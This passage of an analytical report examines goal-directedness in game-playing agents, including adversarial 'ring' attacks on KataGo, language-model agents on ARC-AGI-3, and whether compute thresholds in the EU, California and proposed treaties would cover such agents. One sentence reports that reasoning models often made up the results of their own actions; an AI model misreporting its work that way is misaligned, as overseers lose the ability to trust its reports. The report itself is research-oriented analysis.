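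They also tried a defence of their own. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat every attacker from the earlier rounds but lost to new ones:

| Defence | New attacker | Attacker's compute, as a share of the defended program's | Attacker's wins | KataGo's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
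| Practice on trap positions | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 6% | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last round's attacker | 26% | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring attacker from outside the nine rounds | Under 5% | 81% | 512 |

Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 simulations per move, so KataGo was well above it in all three tests. The variations on the ring attack look similar to people and are about equally easy for them to stop, but KataGo had to learn to stop each one almost separately.

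KataGo's vulnerability to the ring attack doesn't seem to come from its type of network, which applies the same small set of weights across the board. The researchers trained a Go program with a Transformer instead, and it reached professional level but was also vulnerable to the attack. They suspect the cause is self-play, because an opponent that evaluates rings incorrectly in the same way never uses the attack.

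AlphaStar trained against exploiter agents meant to find this kind of weakness, yet professionals could still spot flaws in its play. Strong average play evidently takes less compute than play that nobody can exploit, and none of the defences shows how much compute unexploitable play would take. Any estimate of the compute needed for a strong agent therefore depends on whether "strong" includes withstanding opponents who look for its mistakes.

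### Measuring goal-directedness

When KataGo loses a ring of stones, it may still be doing its best to win but misjudging the board. Formal measures of goal-directedness treat such mistakes differently depending on whether they adjust for the agent's skill.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett: it makes sense to attribute a goal to something if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of what an agent will do. One assumes that it is pursuing a particular goal with some degree of competence, and the other that it chooses at random:

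MEG = average log-probability of its actions under the best goal-based prediction − the same average under random choice

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It can see which one, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Assuming that the mouse wants cheese gives a range of predictions, from a coin toss for a hopeless mouse to certainty for a perfect one. The best of these gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8:

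Goal-based prediction: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Random choice: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

MEG ≈ −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A game agent would score higher on MEG for beating a strong opponent, such as a Go champion, than for beating a beginner. Success is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming at a goal when many policies would achieve it. When MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier to reach in a small grid test by enlarging the target area, the best policy's measured goal-directedness towards that goal fell.

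Long games also raise the highest possible score. For a Go player making 100 moves with up to 362 choices each, the maximum is:

100 × ln 362 ≈ 590

For one Dota hero, 20,000 decisions with 8,000 to 80,000 choices each give a maximum of about 180,000 to 230,000 (own arithmetic). These maximums can't be used to rank the agents, because they mostly reflect the size of the game. An agent reaches the maximum only if it always plays the single best move, and nobody knows the best moves in Go or Dota 2.

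MEG does not measure breadth, so a perfect Go program does not score lower for being unable to play chess. A program that always picks the worst move scores as high as one that always picks the best, since both are equally predictable from the goal. The score applies only to the situations measured. KataGo would score well over ordinary games and worse over games that contain the ring trap, although its weights are the same in both.

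The score also depends on which goal is chosen. Swift flew the same way whether it was ahead or behind, whereas a pilot who only wanted to win would fly more safely when well ahead. "Minimise expected time" should therefore predict Swift's behaviour better than "finish ahead of this opponent".

Nobody could compute MEG exactly for any of the six agents' full tasks. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a grid of 40 squares and warn that computing it may be intractable for larger problems. MEG is more useful here for showing which kinds of evidence should count.

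Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, adjust for skill instead. They compare an agent's result with the best it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result)

Suppose an agent has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choice gives 15 cm on average, and full use of the agent's measuring skill would give 17 cm (these heights are invented). A 16 cm tower is halfway between the two, so it scores 0.5. An agent that measures badly can still score 1 if it fully uses the skill it has.

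KataGo's blunder doesn't lower its score on this measure if it lacks the ability to recognise surrounded rings. The six agents would probably all score close to 1, because their training rewarded only one task and gave them no incentive to perform below their ability. That supports the first part of the claim, but a high score is easy to get, since the five-stick player from the opening section could score 1 too.

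Neither measure distinguishes goal pursuit from excellent habits. Psychologists do, as Everitt and colleagues note. A goal-directed action depends on its outcome, while a habit continues even when the outcome no longer matters. OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, Sophy and Swift go straight from observation to action, without comparing outcomes first. If winning stopped being the goal, they would keep playing the same way until someone retrained them. AlphaGo Zero and MuZero do compare outcomes when they search, but only by the standard of value they learned in training.

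### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can use unlimited practice or built-in knowledge to make a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but hardly able to generalise. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones.

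The game agents fit this description well. OpenAI Five practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It also had help from built-in knowledge, as did AlphaStar and Swift. MuZero had to learn each Atari game from scratch. EfficientZero is a partial exception because it matched human performance with about as much practice as people had, but it too learned each game from scratch.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions whether his definition of intelligence as efficient learning covers everything people mean by the word. It does accept that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, and that training data and prior knowledge can inflate performance at chess or Go.

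The best reply is that Chollet defines intelligence, while the first part of the claim is about agency. On philosophers' standard account, as MacDermott and colleagues summarise it, agency is the capacity for intentional action, which goals help to explain. Neither that account nor the working definition from the opening section requires more than one goal.

This reply works for the first part of the claim but not for the third. The conclusion that agency in general takes little compute assumes that an agent with many goals, or one in an unfamiliar setting, would also take little compute to train. The six agents provide no evidence for that assumption, since their developers kept the task fixed and the agents gained their skill through extensive practice. A household robot or an office assistant meets new situations daily and can't practice each one that much.

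### Language models as agents

A language model takes its goal as part of its input, so one trained model can work towards a different goal in each conversation. This gives it a much wider range of goals than any of the six agents, but early tests suggested that it pursued them less fully.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five blocks of unknown height. It could take any number of measurements, each off by about 10 per cent. The researchers also asked it to estimate the height of a single block, to find out how well it could measure.

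Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, but was far from enough to close the gap between its performance and its abilities.

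Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measuring, so the cause may not have been a general lack of persistence. A game agent has no such competing aims. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions, so the test covered a kind of model that developers have since moved beyond.

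*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that one such agent coped when the researchers altered its surroundings without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers warn that repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal pursuit, which is also a difficulty in interpreting KataGo's blunders.

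### Unfamiliar games

The strongest evidence on language models comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of short turn-based games from a series of tests Chollet began. The games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Scores depend on whether the player succeeds and how few actions it needs. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people can solve all of them.

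*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports two sets of scores for Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026. Each set used a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

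| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

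Memory made a large difference for Sol too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels when its earlier reasoning was retained. An agent that loses its reasoning after each turn has to work out its plan again, so a low score may then reflect forgetting more than weak goal pursuit. Game agents also depend on the surrounding software. AlphaGo Zero, for example, was far weaker without its search.

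Astra also learned the games quickly. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. In a separate test where it could write and run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

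MuZero also learns a model of each game, but it took about 5 billion moves of practice to do so for one Atari game. Astra looks far better by Chollet's standard of learning efficiently from experience, but this comparison overstates Astra's advantage because Chollet's definition also includes what a system knew beforehand. Astra began with everything it had learned in pretraining, and its full training run probably took thousands of times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's. Astra is therefore evidence that one agent can adapt to many new goals, but not that such an agent takes little compute to train.

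TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that a newer version of Astra had become the first model to reach 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, though users complained of faults. The score is comparable with the earlier 99.9 per cent only if both came from the same kind of harness. Either way, the benchmark can measure little further improvement.

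A perfect score on ARC Prize's games wouldn't show strong goal pursuit in every respect. ARC Prize cautions that the games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite endings, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. The patrols in the maze don't study the player for weaknesses, as a Go opponent can. GPT-5.6 Sol has also finished Pokémon FireRed, a much longer game, but the opponents in it are part of the game's software.

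None of these tests pitted a language model against an expert opponent such as KataGo or a StarCraft professional. Astra adapted quickly to a range of games without an opposing player, while AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five won games against opponents. These results measure different abilities, so the language models' success at unfamiliar games doesn't show that they could match the older agents' strength at Go or Dota 2.

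## What compute limits would have caught

No compute limit now in force in the EU or California would have applied to any of the six agents. Some proposed treaties would set limits low enough to cover AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and MuZero's Go agent. A limit low enough to cover Sophy or Swift would also cover a great deal of ordinary computing.

### Laws in force

The main compute limit in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than this is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack, but can contest the classification. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run used about 3 per cent of the limit, and the rule wouldn't have applied anyway because a Go program isn't a general-purpose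 model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure to help developers judge which models are general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a model probably counts if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar used more compute than that but can't generate any of these outputs. The guidelines give the example of a model trained to play chess or video games with 10^24 FLOP, and place it outside the rules.

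The Commission's draft set a lower threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. OpenAI Five and MuZero's Go agent would also have exceeded it. The Commission says it raised the threshold because several of its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits.

EU law can cover a general agent trained with little compute. Under the guidelines, which aren't binding, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can count as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. Officials would have to notice such an agent by some means other than its training compute.

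California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to developers of general models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. They must publish safety information and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to train. AlphaGo Zero used about 1/300 of that much compute. Counting integer operations matters for a system like this one because its self-play probably ran on chips that work with 8-bit integers.

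### Proposed caps and bans

Anthony Aguirre's proposed limits are also far above the compute used to train the game agents. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, he proposes that developers in the United States register training runs above 10^25 FLOP and that governments ban any model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. Rough estimates for the largest language models of 2026 range from 6 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, so some may already exceed the training cap. He also proposes a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a finished system runs. That cap wouldn't have affected AlphaGo Zero's search either, since the four TPUs it used in matches had a combined peak of about 3.7 × 10^14 operations per second (own arithmetic, here and below).

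Aguirre adds tiers that depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, not on compute. A system strong in two of the three would need registration before training, and a safety case and independent audits before release. The appendix names MuZero as strong in both generality and intelligence, though that label fits the training method better than any single trained agent.

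Swift would probably fall into the same tier, because the appendix lists robots as examples of strong autonomy and Swift flew at expert level. This rule is the only one considered here that might have covered Swift. The other agents match human experts but are narrow and act only inside games, so they would probably count as strong in intelligence alone and need no approval to train. An earlier proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Governance Framework Figure* (2023), puts a system that only plays chess in its lowest tier, which has no requirements.

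The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance approval for those above 10^22 FLOP. The treaty's definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning and repeated self-play.

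| Limit | Effect | Agents with enough compute | Agents covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | None | None |
| EU guidelines, 10^23 | Indicator of a general-purpose model | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar | None |
| California, 10^26 | Duty to disclose | None | None |
| Aguirre, 10^25 | Duty to register | None | None |
| Aguirre, 10^27 | Ban | None | None |
| Treaty draft, 10^22 | Approval before training | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar, OpenAI Five, MuZero (Go) | The same four |
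| Treaty draft, 10^24 | Ban | None | None |

MuZero's place in the table is the least certain, because the range for its Go run starts at 6 × 10^21 FLOP. MuZero's 57 Atari agents took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP in total, but each was trained in a separate run of about 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

To get approval under the treaty, a developer would have to hand over its training code, data and a compute estimate, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. The treaty's technical body could approve a set of small changes to the training in advance, but OpenAI Five went through more than twenty "surgeries" (changes made partway through training), one of which more than tripled the number of weights. Its developers would probably have had to apply again several times. However, the treaty allows exemptions for activities that its technical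 body considers safe, such as self-driving cars, and a Go program might well qualify.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. This is the limit that matters most for turning language models into agents. If DeepSeek-V3 had existed before the treaty, training it into the reasoning model R1 would have come close to the limit, at 1.6 × 10^22 to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Aguirre's accounting rules would instead add the compute used to pretrain V3, for a total of about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

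*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other treaty proposals, with limits ranging from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI). Even a limit of 10^21 FLOP would cover only the same four agents. To cover Sophy, a limit would have to be below about 5.5 × 10^18 FLOP, which is less than Google used to train the original Transformer in 2017.

How compute is counted can matter as much as the limit. If a regulator counted weight updates alone, as OpenAI did for OpenAI Five, AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run would come to 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP and fall below every limit mentioned here. AlphaStar's total would fall below 10^23 FLOP if someone mistook its four-chip boards for single chips.

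### Repeating the runs on 16 GPUs

Scher and colleagues would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an NVIDIA data-centre GPU that can do about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would do:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

Repeating AlphaStar's training on them would take about a year:

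2 × 10^23 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 3.1 × 10^7 s ≈ 362 days

It would take 107 days with the lower figure of 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is probably based on the mistake about chips and boards. The table gives the same calculation for the other runs and lists the simulation that the calculation leaves out.

| Run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Simulation in the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 3 × 10^23 | 18 months | Negligible |
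| AlphaStar | 2 × 10^23 | 12 months | 2.2 million core-days |
| OpenAI Five | 9 × 10^22 | 163 days | 14 to 31 million CPU-days |
| MuZero, Go | 3.5 × 10^22 | 63 days | Negligible |
| Rerun | 1.8 × 10^22 | 33 days | 2.8 million CPU-days |
| KataGo, 19-day run | 2.2 × 10^21 | 4 days | Negligible |
| MuZero, one Atari game | 4.5 × 10^20 | 20 hours | Not published |
| Sophy | 5.5 × 10^18 | 14 minutes | 147 to 252 console-days |
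| Swift | 3 × 10^14 | 0.05 seconds | Part of the original 50 minutes |

These times are reasonable estimates for the board games, but for the other agents the simulator would often limit training speed. Training Rerun in 33 days would require about 85,000 CPUs to run the games, and training Sophy in 14 minutes would require roughly 15,000 to 26,000 PlayStations. Swift's networks couldn't fully use even one GPU, so its original training time of 50 minutes is a better estimate than the 0.05 seconds.

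The restriction on chips therefore protects the treaty's higher limit better than its lower one. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 16 H100s about five years, long enough to discourage most people, but a run of 10^22 FLOP would take them only 18 days. (The draft says about a week, which assumes that the chips work at nearly full speed.) Someone with half a million dollars could repeat Rerun's network training without declaring it, provided they could also find the CPUs.

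Larger clusters could also be hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that hidden computing capacity becomes harder to detect as the limit falls. Satellites can reliably spot sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s could repeat AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run in about 21 hours.

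Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking new chips, because so few companies can make them. But their analysis leaves out consumer GPUs and CPUs. Swift learned on a consumer GPU, and the Dota 2 simulations ran mostly on CPUs.

### The case against compute as a filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made a broad case against such limits in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed limits likely to fail. It lists several ways in which a system can become more capable without crossing a limit on training:

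- It can do more computation when it runs.
- Its developer can train it on the outputs of a larger model.
- Its developer can fine-tune an existing model, typically for less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining.

The game agents support parts of this case. AlphaGo Zero owed much of its strength to search during play, which a limit on training compute doesn't count. Better methods can also quickly bring a given level of skill under a fixed limit. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, which had taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, with a total well below the treaty's approval threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by an average factor of three a year, which is one reason their treaty restricts research into better algorithms as well as training.

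Compute is also a poor way to rank the six by what they could do outside a game, since it puts a Go program at the top and Swift, the only robot, at the bottom. This doesn't show that Swift was dangerous, but a regulator worried about autonomous machines would learn nothing useful from its compute total.

### The reply: a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend compute limits for a narrower purpose, as one tool among many for regulating general-purpose models and not sufficient alone. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) summarises their argument that regulators can use compute as an initial filter, because it correlates with capability and is easy to measure, and then look more closely at the models it picks out.

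This answers much of the objection from game agents. A filter for general-purpose models hasn't failed when it misses a racing program, and the EU has separate rules for narrow systems, based on what they are used for. But this answer holds only if the filter tests for generality as well as compute. A limit of 10^23 FLOP alone would have caught AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar, which were of no concern as general-purpose models. The Commission's condition about language excludes them.

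Compute limits don't help with a narrow agent trained for harmful work, such as breaking into computer networks. Such an agent, if trained with as much compute as OpenAI Five, would be below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk by a factor of about 110, and it might not count as general-purpose anyway.

Lowering the general limit would be a clumsy remedy, because existing limits already cover more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Regulators may face more pressure to raise their limits than to lower them.

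### Lower limits for particular domains

The limit could instead be lowered only for more dangerous kinds of models. A 2023 US executive order took this approach before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

A similar limit of 10^23 FLOP for agents trained by reinforcement learning would have covered AlphaGo Zero and, on the central estimate, AlphaStar, but would have narrowly missed OpenAI Five. A limit of 10^22 FLOP would have covered the same four agents as the treaty. Neither limit would separate harmless agents from harmful ones, so the rule would also have to specify the task.

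A rule for agents that learn by trial and error is harder to write than one for biological models. A regulator can recognise a biological model by the data it learns from, which exist before training starts. An agent that learns by trial and error makes most of its own data, so a rule would have to refer to the simulator or the goal. This might work for an agent that practises attacks on simulated computer networks, since the practice environment would reveal its purpose. It would work less well for a general language model that learns the same skill as a small part of its training.

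For controlling small vehicles, even a domain limit seems hopeless. The biological limit of 10^23 is about 300 million times Swift's total, and a limit below that total would cover anyone who trained a small neural network on a home computer. Scher and colleagues, who favour much stricter controls than any government has adopted, doubt that authorities could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable. The engineering, the test flights and the need for a motion-capture hall, rather than the compute, probably held back Swift's imitators. Rules for autonomous drones would have to apply to the aircraft or their use, because almost anyone with a gaming computer could run the training.
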